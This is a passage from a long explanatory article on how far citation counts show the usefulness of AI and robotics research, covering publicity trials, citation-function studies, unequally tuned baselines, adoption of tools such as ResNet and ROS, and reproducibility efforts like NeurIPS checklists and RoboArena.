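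The largest trial did find a significant gain. Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach (2021), in *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform*, randomly chose 1,600 of 3,200 articles from 64 journals and paid for links to them on other journals' websites through TrendMD, an article recommendation service. The six-month campaign bought 96,000 clicks for $9,600. After a year, the promoted articles had 50 percent more citations than the controls. After three years the lead was 28 percent, with averages of 48.1 and 37.5 citations.

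Two of the three researchers created TrendMD, and the third worked for it. Random assignment limits how much their involvement could affect the result, but chance left the groups somewhat unequal. Before the campaign started, the promoted articles in health and medicine averaged 3.1 citations, against 1.9 for the controls. That field accounts for about 45 percent of the overall citation gap after three years. In chemistry and materials science, which accounts for another 15 percent, the promoted articles came from journals with higher average impact.

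The size of the gain is also hard to believe. Each promoted article received 60 paid clicks and ended up with 10.5 more citations than the average control. For promotion to explain the gain, roughly one click in six would have had to produce a citation. Kudlow and colleagues also found that articles with more clicks gained more citations, even after they allowed for earlier citations. But the number of clicks was not random, because TrendMD showed links more often when they seemed relevant to readers, and readers chose what to click on. Better papers could therefore have attracted both more clicks and more citations.

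None of the eight fields showed a significant gain by itself. In engineering and computer science, the closest field to AI in any of these trials, the promoted articles averaged 45.4 citations and the controls 36.8, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance with 200 articles in each group.

### Why the results differ

Differences in audience may explain part of the disagreement. Each post in the trial by Branch and colleagues led to an average of 18 clicks. If one visitor in 20 later cited the article, an invented but generous rate, each post would add about one citation. At the same rate, a post by AK would need about 200 clicks to explain the whole gap between medians of 14 and 24. An account that specialises in new AI papers could plausibly get that many from researchers. Branch and colleagues point out that scientists with more than 10,000 followers typically have as many followers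 from the general public as from science. Films of robots reach far more people, but hardly any of those viewers write papers.

The effect of a post on readership can also depend on who posts it. Davis (2019), in *Can Twitter, Facebook, and Other Social Media Drive Downloads, Citations?*, describes a radiology trial in which posts from the editors' own accounts brought more visits to the articles, but posts from the journal's account did not. Most of the trials Davis reviewed found little or no effect even on readership.

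Publicity may also raise citation counts more in a fast-moving field such as AI. *Paper Espresso* (2026) analysed 35 months of daily AI papers and found that the typical topic lost half its popularity within a month. Researchers who miss the shirt preprint in its first weeks may have moved on to other topics before they could find it another way. But an ecologist who needs a paper on coral can still find it through a search three years later, so a post that helps them find it sooner may add nothing to its final citation count.

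Small trials also can't rule out a useful effect. The life-science evidence makes it unlikely that an ordinary scientist's post doubles a paper's citations, but it is consistent with the 33 percent that Haque and Ginsparg found. In AI, the curators' posts probably cause some of the extra citations, and the curators' good judgement probably explains a substantial part of the rest. The present data don't show how much each contributes.

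A simple randomized experiment could test whether publicity raises citation counts. AK could list the papers worth sharing each day and post a random half of them. If posting raises a paper's chance of beating the median citation count from 50 to 60 percent, the formula for comparing two robots gives about 385 papers in each group as enough to detect the effect. AK shared around 155 papers a month over the period Weissburg and colleagues studied, so gathering the papers would take about five months, and citations would take a few years to accumulate. Komatsuzaki would have to cooperate, because AK has also posted 65 percent of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared, and readers might see a paper from one account that the other withheld.

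### Companies and conferences as publicists

Recent work on AI papers has mostly measured how well attention predicts citations. *GitScholar* (2026) found that early reactions on GitHub, where programmers share code, predict an AI paper's later citations about as well as its authors' reputations do. This could help readers decide what to look at, but it doesn't show that the reactions cause citations, because programmers may be reacting to useful work that would have been cited anyway.

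The choice of conference is also a form of publicity because it affects who hears about a paper. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compares language-processing papers at general machine learning conferences with the most similar papers from the same year at specialist ones. Those at the general conferences received about 75 percent more citations. The paper attributes the difference to the venue rather than to who publishes there, and a bigger audience is a plausible reason. But reviewers at the two kinds of conference may also accept different papers on the same topic, and papers with similar abstracts may not have equally strong results.

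Big companies can reach an audience without a curator or a conference. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 42 people who work on language model safety. Most agreed that an author's prominence and institution affect how visible a paper is, and four mentioned, without being asked about them specifically, that blog posts from laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic can make a substantial difference. Only four people said this, and they were describing visibility rather than citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports the citation advantage stated in its title, but companies also provide computing power, experienced colleagues and well-known names, any of which could bring citations without a press release.

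No study seems to have isolated how much a company's announcement adds to an AI paper's citations. Comparing papers from the same company, with and without a blog post, would remove differences between companies in money and reputation. But companies presumably announce the papers they think are best, and those might have been cited more anyway.

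## Whether heavily cited work proves useful

Whatever brought the shirt paper its 400 citations, a laundry or a rival laboratory would want to know whether the method is any good. Hundreds of groups may now fold cloth this way, or hundreds of introductions may simply list the paper among others. Four tests help to tell these cases apart:

- **Later research builds on it.** Other groups use or extend the folding method, and would have had to work differently without it.
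- **The gain survives a fair comparison.** The robot still beats older methods after somebody has tuned those methods just as carefully.
- **Practitioners adopt it.** Laundries, robot makers or scientists in other fields use the method in their own work.
- **It lasts.** People still use it ten years later.

A paper can pass some of these tests and fail others. Researchers may build for years on a method that never outperformed the one it replaced, and engineers may rely daily on a tool that few of them cite.

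### Why authors cite papers

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that scientists cite mainly to give credit to people whose work they used. Others think that authors cite to persuade, for example by putting a famous name beside a doubtful claim. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, reviewed 41 studies and found evidence of both. They conclude that only a small percentage of citations are influential, but the studies sorted citations in such different ways that an exact percentage is hard to give. In one sample of engineering papers, 30 percent of the passages that cited earlier work criticised it, compared with 3.4 percent in a sample of papers citing a well-known management article.

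Much of the later work on citations in computer science builds on *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015). For that study, an expert sorted 465 citations in papers on language processing into four kinds.

| Kind of citation | Label | What it would look like for the shirt paper |
|---|---|---|
| Related work | Incidental | An introduction lists the paper among recent work on cloth |
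| Comparison | Incidental | A new robot's score appears beside the shirt robot's |
| Using the work | Important | Another group runs the folding software |
| Extending the work | Important | Another group adapts the method to trousers |

Only 14.6 percent of the citations were labelled important, and given the sample size, the true share could be anywhere from about 11 to 18 percent. If the shirt paper were typical, about 58 of its 400 citations would come from people who had used or extended the method. A second expert labelled some of the same citations and agreed with the first 94 percent of the time on whether they were important or incidental, so the result doesn't depend much on one person's judgment. However, the share would be higher if comparisons were counted as important rather than incidental. A method that every new method is expected to beat has some influence on a field, even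 if nobody else uses it.

Later teams have used language models to sort far more citations. *In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis* (Arnaout, Sternlicht and colleagues, 2025) counted a citation as revealing impact if the citing authors adopted, extended, criticised or corrected the earlier work. *Crystal* (Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) gave a model all of a paper's references at once so that it could rank them against each other, and covered more than 46,000 papers that cite language-processing research published in 1996 or 2000. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted the citations in 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025 by whether the authors supported the cited work, contrasted it with their own or merely mentioned it. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede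 and colleagues, 2022) instead asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields how much particular references had influenced them.

| Study | Who judged | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valenzuela and colleagues | An expert reader | Used or extended | 15% |
| Collison and colleagues | Language model | High impact on the citing paper | 17–19% |
| Liu and colleagues | Language model | Supporting | 21% |
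| Liu and colleagues | Language model | Contrasting, including rivals and baselines | 19% |
| Arnaout and colleagues (computer science) | Language model | Adopted, extended, criticised or corrected | 34% |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | The citing authors | More than a little influence | 46% |

Citing authors reported the largest share of influential citations. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that a reader can't see an influence that the author never spells out, so studies of the text probably undercount. Authors may also be reluctant to admit that a paper they cited meant little to them. Even so, they reported that 54 percent of citations reflected little or no influence.

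The automatic judges also make many mistakes. Collison and colleagues tested theirs on 1,783 passages that people had labelled. The version they used for the 1996 and 2000 papers matched the human labels 75 percent of the time and missed almost half of the citations that people had marked as revealing impact. A program that always answered "no impact" would have been right 67 percent of the time. On the same passages, Arnaout and colleagues' method was right 61 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the model. It was therefore no more accurate than always answering "no impact", though it did better on scores that give both kinds of citation equal weight.

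Pride and Knoth (2017), in *Incidental or influential?*, found that the number of times a paper mentions a reference is a good guide to how much the reference influenced it. They also found that similarity between the two abstracts was among the best clues, though Valenzuela and colleagues had ranked it last.

### Whether famous papers receive better citations

Teplitskiy and colleagues found that citations to the most cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence as citations to less cited papers, even though authors might be expected to mention famous papers just because readers know them. A raw citation count would therefore understate how much more influential the most cited papers are.

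But they also found in an experiment that researchers thought less of a paper's quality when shown that it had few citations. Their survey suggests that people read papers more superficially when they think the papers are poor. Part of a famous paper's influence may therefore come from its fame. If the shirt paper already has 400 citations, a student is more likely to read its method section closely, and so to use the method.

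The advantage looks smaller in computer science. Arnaout and colleagues found that 38 percent of citations to heavily cited papers (their top 20 percent) revealed impact, compared with 32 percent for the rest. In medicine, the share was 36 percent for heavily cited papers and 56 percent for the rest. Age mattered more in computer science, where the share was 58 percent for papers from the last five years and 33 percent for older ones. Arnaout and colleagues think that AI papers have an immediate influence and then enter a "legacy" phase, in which authors cite them mostly as background.

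Software may soon weaken the link between citations and influence. Liu and colleagues removed citing sentences from the 2025 papers and asked six language models to fill the gaps with real references. The models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen. Their citations were also less critical. Between 11 and 17 percent contrasted the cited work with the new paper, against 19 percent of the human ones, and when a human author had written a contrasting sentence, the models replaced it with a supporting one in 12 to 31 percent of cases. The models, which included GPT-5.1, are now about a year old or more, and they were given little more than the neighbouring sentences and the paper's title. An author would normally give a model much more context. Still, if authors let software choose references this way, popular papers will gain citations because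 they are already popular.

### How a result can reproduce and still be no advance

Even a citation from someone who used the method doesn't show that the method was better than earlier ones, because nearly every learning system's score depends on how long its makers search for good hyperparameters.

Suppose that two folding methods are equally good. If somebody picks settings at random, each method folds 60 percent of shirts on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points from one choice of settings to another. The best of k choices will then score, on average, about

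60 + 10 × eₖ

where eₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. A group that tries 100 settings for its own method and ten for the older one can therefore expect to report about 85 percent against 75.

The group has not cheated, and a second laboratory that ran the same code with the same settings would get 85 and 75 again. But the new method is no better than the old one. Reproducing the paper can't reveal this, because the second team copies the badly tuned baseline. To find out, somebody has to tune both methods with the same effort.

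### Image generators

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs. One network generates images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves through this competition. Researchers then proposed many variants. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues at Google Brain compared seven versions, including the original.

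They used the same network design for nearly all the versions and trained each on four collections of images. For each combination they tried 100 random choices of settings, then trained the best one 50 more times from different random starting points. They scored the images with the Fréchet inception distance, which passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network and compares the results:

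FID = ‖μₓ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σₓ + Σ_g − 2(ΣₓΣ_g)^½)

Here μₓ and Σₓ are the mean and covariance of the network's responses to the real images, and μ_g and Σ_g are those for the generated ones. Lower scores are better.

| Version | Digits | Clothing | Small photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (non-saturating) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
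| Wasserstein with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that nothing consistently beat the original GAN, but the newer designs did a little better in their results than that suggests. The Wasserstein GAN had a better (lower) average score on all four datasets. Its lead on digits was smaller than the variation between runs, but on faces it led by almost 14 points, several times the variation between runs.

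Their other conclusion, that the ranking changes with the images and the amount of tuning, has firmer support. The version with the gradient penalty was the best of the seven on faces and the worst on digits. A weak version with a lot of tuning could also beat a strong one with little. A paper that reported only its best score on one collection of images could have made almost any of these methods look like progress.

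The experiments took the equivalent of nearly seven years on one graphics processor but covered only modest networks and simple images. Lucic and colleagues warned that larger networks might separate the methods more clearly, and later tests found some differences. *StudioGAN* (2022) describes a shared library in which researchers can rebuild 30 published GANs and compare them on equal terms. In those tests, StyleGAN2 tended to make more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN, and it was harder to train on collections whose classes looked very different. These differences don't make either design better for every purpose.

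### Language models and recommender systems

Lipton and Steinhardt's example from language modelling comes from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017). The paper compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and one produced by an automatic search. A tuning program chose the settings for all three, and each network had the same number of adjustable parameters. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On a standard collection of newspaper text, networks with 24 to 28 million parameters scored as follows.

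| Design | Earlier published scores | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014), 69.0 (2016) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design from automatic search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first, leading the searched design by 1.4. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 is too large to be luck. On a larger collection of Wikipedia text the three designs were nearly tied, so the safest conclusion is that the newer designs hadn't improved on the LSTM.

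Part of the LSTM's gain came from improvements that other researchers had published in the meantime, such as using one table of word representations for both input and output. When Melis and colleagues removed that technique, the LSTM's score worsened by 4.9 points and the highway network's by 2.4. The useful advance was a technique that helped both designs, though it was less glamorous than a new kind of network.

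The tuning program ran about 1,500 trials to find these settings for a single network. Few groups could have run that many for their own method in 2017, let alone for everyone else's.

Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, examined neural networks that predict what a person will like from what other people liked. They looked at networks published at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018 and could reproduce 12 of them. Simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12. One such method finds people with similar tastes and recommends what they chose. The study extends an earlier conference paper, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019).

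This is the clearest evidence that reproducible work isn't necessarily progress, because all 12 had passed the reproduction test. The finding doesn't extend to recommenders that also use information such as product pictures or descriptions, which the study left out.

The software engineer Denny Britz collects similar cases in his essay *Replication Issues in AI research*. Metric learning trains a network to judge how alike two things are, such as two photographs of a face. When researchers rebuilt its methods under the same conditions, those from 2006 performed about as well as those from 2019. Some of the published code had used the test data to choose its settings. In research on pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting connections, a quarter of the papers included no comparison with another pruning method.

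These studies can't show how much of AI's reported progress is illusory, because researchers usually run large comparisons where they already suspect a problem, and a study that confirmed every published ranking would be harder to publish. Britz himself mentions that after years of competition on the same ImageNet test pictures, researchers collected new ones and found no sign that reusing the old ones had produced false gains. The classifiers scored lower on the new pictures, but those that had done better on the old ones still did better.

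### The Transformer and its modifications

Some of the most cited work has held up well in fair comparisons. By 2021 researchers had published dozens of changes to the Transformer, and a team at Google led by Sharan Narang tested many of them in one shared setting. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Several of the gains reported in the papers proposing these changes seem to have depended on details of the software used for testing.

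Narang's team noted that practitioners had adopted relatively few of these changes. Companies that train large models pay for every extra hour of computing, so they have a strong reason to drop a change that doesn't help. They seem to have sorted the useful changes from the rest without waiting for a formal study, much as Donoho would expect. A few small changes did help, including a different activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input), which many large language models now use.

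The original Transformer therefore passes a test that most models derived from it failed. By then it had also displaced the LSTM, so the LSTM's lead in 2017 was real but brief. A careful comparison shows which existing method is best, but that may matter little once somebody invents a better one.

### Training optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's connections during training. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014, and researchers have since proposed hundreds of alternatives, many of which beat Adam in the experiments presented with them. Britz describes a study in which the ranking of optimisers changed with the amount of tuning. Adam was the easiest to tune but not always the best after extensive tuning.

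An optimiser that is easy to tune is useful in a way that a table of best scores doesn't show. A laboratory that can afford only five training runs needs an optimiser that works in at least one of them. In 2021, Robin Schmidt and colleagues compared 15 popular optimisers in more than 50,000 training runs and found that no newer method consistently beat Adam. Lucic and colleagues had trained their image generators with Adam because it was the most popular optimiser among GAN researchers, and Melis and colleagues had used a variant of it.

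AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, was designed to make such comparisons fair. It measures how long each optimiser takes to reach a fixed score on several tasks, using the same hardware, and treats tuning as part of the method. Its organisers also put a lot of work into tuning the baseline, a relative of Adam. In the first competition, which ended in 2024, Distributed Shampoo won among optimisers allowed a limited search for settings, training networks about 28 percent faster than the baseline. The winner among self-tuning optimisers, which were allowed no search, was about 8 percent faster.

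A 28 percent saving is worth a lot to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. But it took ten years and many papers to establish a gain of that size over Adam under strict rules, and researchers who read only the papers would have expected a much larger one.

### Heavily cited work that became everyday equipment

Some famous papers easily pass all four tests. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual networks, which add the input of a group of layers to its output. Each group then only has to learn a correction, which lets engineers train networks with more than a hundred layers. The Transformer uses the same shortcut around each of its parts, so chatbot users rely on an idea from the residual network paper, and probably on a network trained with a descendant of the Adam optimizer, though few of them will ever cite either paper.

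Outside the chatbots, the best data come from *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025). Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues searched more than half a million papers that cite foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that people can adapt to many tasks. Only about 38 percent of the citing papers had used or adapted a model, and the others had just discussed one, so counting every citing paper as a user would have overstated real use by 160 percent.

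The team estimates that in 2023 about 60,500 papers used a foundation model unchanged and 20,700 adapted one. Vision models account for 62 percent of all use, although companies and laboratories build far more language models than vision models. The early vision networks AlexNet, VGG and ResNet were especially common before 2018.

Scientists also keep using models for years. The typical model was 3.3 years old when a linguist or chemist used it and 6 years old when a physicist did. Scientists keep using older models partly because the models are good, and partly out of habit and to save money, since small old models run on ordinary computers. Trišović and colleagues regard much of this as a missed opportunity, because newer models perform better.

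Sharing a model seems to help it get adopted. Since 2019, 78 percent of the models that scientists adopted were downloadable, compared with only 48 percent of the models in the team's catalogue. Popular models may be downloadable partly because their makers wanted them to be popular, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. The study also doesn't count use by organisations that publish nothing, such as a hospital or a phone maker, or papers that use a model without citing it.

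A method can also be widely used when its published results have had little checking. Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 papers, including the one that introduced XGBoost, a program that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees. They had time for only two of that paper's four experiments, both of which agreed with the original. Data scientists have used XGBoost on their own problems for a decade, which is much stronger evidence that it works than any reproduction of the paper could be.

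### Most-cited lists and test-of-time awards

In 2025 the news staff of *Nature* combined several citation databases to rank the most cited papers of the twenty-first century. The residual network paper came first. The top ten also included the Transformer paper, the AlexNet paper and a 2001 paper on random forests, a method based on decision trees. Most of the rest also provided something people use, such as a formula for analysing gene activity, a program for working out crystal structures or a manual of psychiatric diagnosis. Papers reporting a discovery were much rarer, probably because later authors stop citing a discovery once it reaches the textbooks but go on citing a tool each time they use it.

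The list is good evidence that the most cited papers are useful, but much weaker evidence that a paper with 400 citations, or even 4,000, is. A fashionable method that failed a fair comparison after three years would never reach the top ten, so the list includes only methods that lasted.

Test-of-time awards have the same limitation, and committees can look up citation counts before they vote, so their choices are not independent evidence that citations identify useful work. The choices are more informative when they reflect something that citation counts don't. Goodfellow's original paper on GANs was one of two papers to win the NeurIPS award in 2024. None of the variants that Lucic and colleagues tested has a comparable standing, which fits their finding that the original was hard to beat.

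The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave its 2024 award to DeCAF, a 2014 paper by Jeff Donahue and colleagues. The paper showed that a network trained to recognise ImageNet pictures also produces useful features for other tasks, such as telling bird species apart. Gundersen and colleagues had counted it as a failed reproduction because the one experiment they finished in 40 hours did not match the published result. Reusing pretrained networks still became normal practice.

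ICML's 2025 Test of Time award went to Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy's 2015 paper on batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network that makes training faster and more stable. In 2018, researchers at MIT found that the paper's explanation of why the method worked was probably wrong, but engineers had adopted the method because it worked and kept using it.

Collison and colleagues tried to find out whether their sorted citations predict awards better than raw counts do. The Association for Computational Linguistics honours papers from 10 and 25 years earlier. Three of its winners ranked in the top four of their year by high-impact citations, out of 577 papers for 1996 and 1,184 for 2000. One of these, a 1996 paper on statistical language processing by Adam Berger and two colleagues, came first with 712. Another winner had 190 and ranked below a paper with 229 that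 did not win an award.

To show that raw counts mislead, they point to a paper that has more citations than Berger's but fewer high-impact citations. They list it as a 1999 psychology journal article on how people find words when they speak, but the citation database had apparently merged it with a 1996 conference paper of the same title. Many of its citations probably come from psychologists, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The case study also covers only three winners, all already famous, so it can't show that sorting citations would have found a useful paper that the raw counts missed.

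### Work that the field recognises late

A paper can also be useful long before it is heavily cited. In 2017, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied this using research articles published in 2001 across all the sciences. They called an article novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and they gave more weight to unlikely combinations. About one article in ten made a new combination.

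The most novel articles varied more in their citation counts than ordinary articles did. Over about 15 years they were more likely to be among the most cited 1 percent of their field, but they had no such advantage in the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and much of their later influence was in other fields.

A committee that judges a researcher on the last three years of citations would therefore undervalue this kind of work. Measuring novelty by the journals a paper cites has weaknesses, because a paper can draw on familiar journals in an original way, and a strange reference list can also mean a muddled paper. The measure would also miss much of the novelty in AI, where a paper on a new network design may cite the same conferences as papers on rival designs. If attention in AI has narrowed since 2017, as Lu and colleagues argue, unusual papers there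 may take even longer to gather citations.

Arnaout and colleagues describe how researchers' use of a 1990s paper by Daphne Koller and Mehran Sahami changed over time. The paper presented a method for choosing which measurements a learning program should use. Researchers used the method directly for about ten years. From 2008 to 2018 they mostly refined it and criticised it for being slow and inaccurate on large problems. Since 2019 others have gone back to it for ideas. The paper has about 1,400 citations, but that total doesn't show whether its influence lasted.

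The ACL papers show the same thing on a larger scale. Collison and colleagues found that the award-winning paper from 2000 kept receiving high-impact citations at a steady rate until 2025. The three papers that ranked above it peaked earlier and then declined faster. A count taken in 2010 would probably have favoured those three even more.

### How far the evidence covers robotics

Almost all of this evidence comes from software. The studies of why authors cite papers drew mainly on language processing, and none examined robotics separately. Robotics models make up only 1.9 percent of the foundation models that Trišović and colleagues catalogued.

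Fair comparisons are also much harder to run on a robot. If somebody repeated the GAN study with folding robots, trying 100 settings per method and making 20 three-minute attempts per setting, each method would take 100 hours and seven methods would take 700. With only 20 attempts per setting, the best result would often be due to luck. Researchers can search for settings in simulation instead, if they trust the simulated cloth. Robotics papers usually have fewer rivals on the same task than GAN papers did, so a weak baseline can probably go unnoticed for longer.

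The evidence of adoption is better. Three kinds of heavily cited work have become ordinary equipment in robotics laboratories:

- The Robot Operating System, or ROS, is free software that lets a robot's cameras, motors and planning programs exchange messages. Morgan Quigley and colleagues presented it at a workshop in 2009, and laboratories and companies still build on it.
- Sampling-based motion planners find a path for an arm by trying random positions and connecting those that don't hit anything. Lydia Kavraki and colleagues published an influential version in 1996, and Steven LaValle described another in a 1998 technical report. Free software packages now include both.
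- Shared object sets give laboratories the same things to pick up. The best known, the YCB set, contains household items such as food cans and tools, and laboratories can order the physical objects.

Two of these works first appeared in a workshop and a technical report, where reviewers would not have judged them as strictly as at a leading conference. All three are things other people can use. Robotics: Science and Systems, a leading conference, gave its first test-of-time award in 2020 to Frank Dellaert's work on how a robot can map its surroundings while tracking its own position. That method also spread as free software.

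No one seems to have checked how many heavily cited robotics papers led to anything comparable to the Robot Operating System (ROS). Citation counts can't answer this, because a company that uses ROS in its warehouse robots has no reason to publish a paper citing it. Willow Garage's PR2, the robot that folded towels in the 2010 film, ran on ROS. Willow Garage has since closed, but its software is now far more widely used than the towel-folding method.

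## Rules, shared tests and cheaper checking

The Robot Operating System spread because other laboratories could install it and build on it. Conferences and journals have tried to make more research usable by others through rules about code, special article formats and robots that many groups share. These remedies take anywhere from an hour of an author's time to weeks of a laboratory's. Few organisers have measured whether the research became more reliable.

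### Code and checklists at NeurIPS

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a policy on code, a checklist for authors and a challenge in which volunteers reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how the programme went.

NeurIPS expected, but did not require, code for accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Authors could wait until the final version to supply it.

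| Conference | Policy on code | With code at submission | With code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may upload it | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The share of NeurIPS papers with code rose by about half in a year, under a policy that required almost nothing of the organisers. The policy probably wasn't the only cause, because ICML reached 67 percent in the same year with a differently worded policy, and code sharing was already growing across the field.

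A link to code is also a weak guarantee. When authors said they had supplied code at submission, reviewers confirmed it for only 71.5 percent of the papers. Reviewers reported 5,298 times that a paper came with code, but they looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315. Reviewers of papers without code said 3,881 times that they wished for it.

Some authors objected that their data were private, and the organisers suggested adding results on a public dataset. Others objected that their company owned the software, though most industry papers did have code by the final version. A third objection was that nobody could afford to rerun the largest experiments, but Pineau and colleagues replied that outsiders had rebuilt both AlphaGo and BERT within months. They accepted that shared code can spread its authors' mistakes, but argued that finding a mistake in existing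 code is still easier than rebuilding a method from scratch.

Working code was rare in robotics. *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction* (Gunes, Broz and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the 800 papers from ICRA 2017. Only 16 referred to code that the researchers managed to build and run, and 15 of those took extensive work by hand. This 2 percent is not comparable with the NeurIPS figures, because building and running code is a harder test than counting links, but it shows that linked code may not be usable.

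Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to checklist questions such as whether the paper defined its error bars. The answers suggest that some people filled in the checklist without much thought. For 87 percent of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics, but for 36 percent they said error bars did not apply to their results. Only 9 percent of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of that 36 percent must have contained experiments.

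Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Papers whose authors answered "yes" were often more likely to be accepted, but careful authors would probably have written better papers without a checklist. Nobody checked how accurate the answers were, and Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of research. The best evidence for checklists comes from medicine, where a standard one for clinical trials has made reports more complete. This makes the reports easier to check, though their conclusions may still be wrong.

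NeurIPS has since made the checklist part of the paper. By 2025 it rejected without review any submission that left the checklist out, and the questions had expanded to cover ethics, licences and the use of language models. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why, so the checklist requires them to disclose missing error bars but not to run the extra trials. Raff and Farris's complaint that conferences adopt such rules without studying them still applies.

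### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

The volunteer challenge began with papers submitted to ICLR in 2018 and moved to NeurIPS in 2019. Participants pick a paper, try to reproduce its main claims and write a report, and they can ask the authors questions on a public website. Many are graduate students whose professors use the challenge as a final course project, so it provides useful training for universities as well as reproduction work that no grant would have funded.

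In the 2019 round, participants from 73 institutions claimed 173 of the roughly 1,420 papers accepted at NeurIPS, or about 12 percent. Reviewers assessed 84 reports, which covered at most 6 percent of the accepted papers. Participants choose their own papers, and students with one semester and a modest computer presumably avoid the experiments that need the most time or computing power. The organisers declined to give papers a reproducibility score because most reports reached mixed conclusions that a single number would hide.

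The challenge published a few of the best reports in the journal ReScience C. From 2023 the organisers directed participants to submit their reports to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which also publishes new methods, so a student who reproduces a paper can now list the work alongside ordinary publications. This addresses the lack of credit for such work, but only for the few people who take part.

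### Reproducible articles in robotics

Robotics has tried a similar incentive with much less success. In 2017 *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* introduced the two-stage format that Bonsignorio had welcomed. The magazine calls the original paper an "R-article" and another group's short report on repeating it an "r-article", and lets the original authors reply. All three go through peer review and a quick check that the data and code are consistent, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Reproducible Articles (R-Articles), Short Replication Articles (r-articles), Reply Articles*.

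The first R-article, on how robots can explore a building in limited time, appeared in September 2019. To attract more, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society waived its open-access fee for up to five R-articles a year for two years (IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, 2019), but only three had appeared by September 2021. As of April 2024, the society's *Tutorials* page listed five open-access R-articles, one from 2019 and two each from 2021 and 2022. Bonsignorio co-wrote one of them.

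Five articles in five years is a small number, and price can't be the main obstacle if authors left free places unused. An R-article takes extra work, yet a hiring committee may count it as just another magazine article. The format also needs a second laboratory that has suitable hardware and is willing to spend months confirming someone else's result.

The main conference on human-robot interaction got a better response in 2020, when it invited papers that reproduced earlier studies or provided tools for doing so. One team repeated an experiment in Europe in which a hidden driver makes a car seem to drive itself, and confirmed earlier findings about how groups of pedestrians react. Another found that a robot's way of sharing attention with people made it seem more socially present to adults who watched it, but could not show the same for children. Gunes and colleagues, who ran this part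 of the conference, regretted that few submissions concerned robotic systems. Most of the accepted work tested people's reactions, which researchers can study with a commercial robot or online.

### Competitions

In a competition, the organisers choose the task and everyone attempts it under the same rules, so a team can't show only its best attempt. The DARPA Robotics Challenge held its finals in California in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Operators helped from a distance over a radio link that the organisers deliberately degraded. A team from the South Korean university KAIST won by finishing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes, while many of the other robots fell over in front of the crowd.

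The audience learned far more about the state of humanoid robots that weekend than it could have from the teams' own films. But each team had only two runs, and the better one counted. A robot that could complete the course half the time would have had a 75 percent chance of finishing at least once. The finals also tested only one course, and every team had to bring a fragile machine to one place on one date. *Robotics and the art of science* praised competitions for building a community and training young researchers, but said they cannot replace rigorous experiments.

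Organisers can avoid the travel by keeping the robots and letting teams send in software, as *RoboDojo* does with 18 real-world tasks on three kinds of robot. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested three control models in three independent rounds. It reports that a model's overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points between rounds, which is very steady for real robots. However, results on single tasks varied more, and the same group ran all three rounds.

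### Distributed tests on matched robots

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked seven academic institutions that own the same type of robot arm to run comparisons in whatever rooms and on whatever tasks they liked, instead of trying to make every laboratory's test identical.

1. A person with a robot (the evaluator) asks a central server for two control models. The server picks them at random and doesn't reveal which they are.
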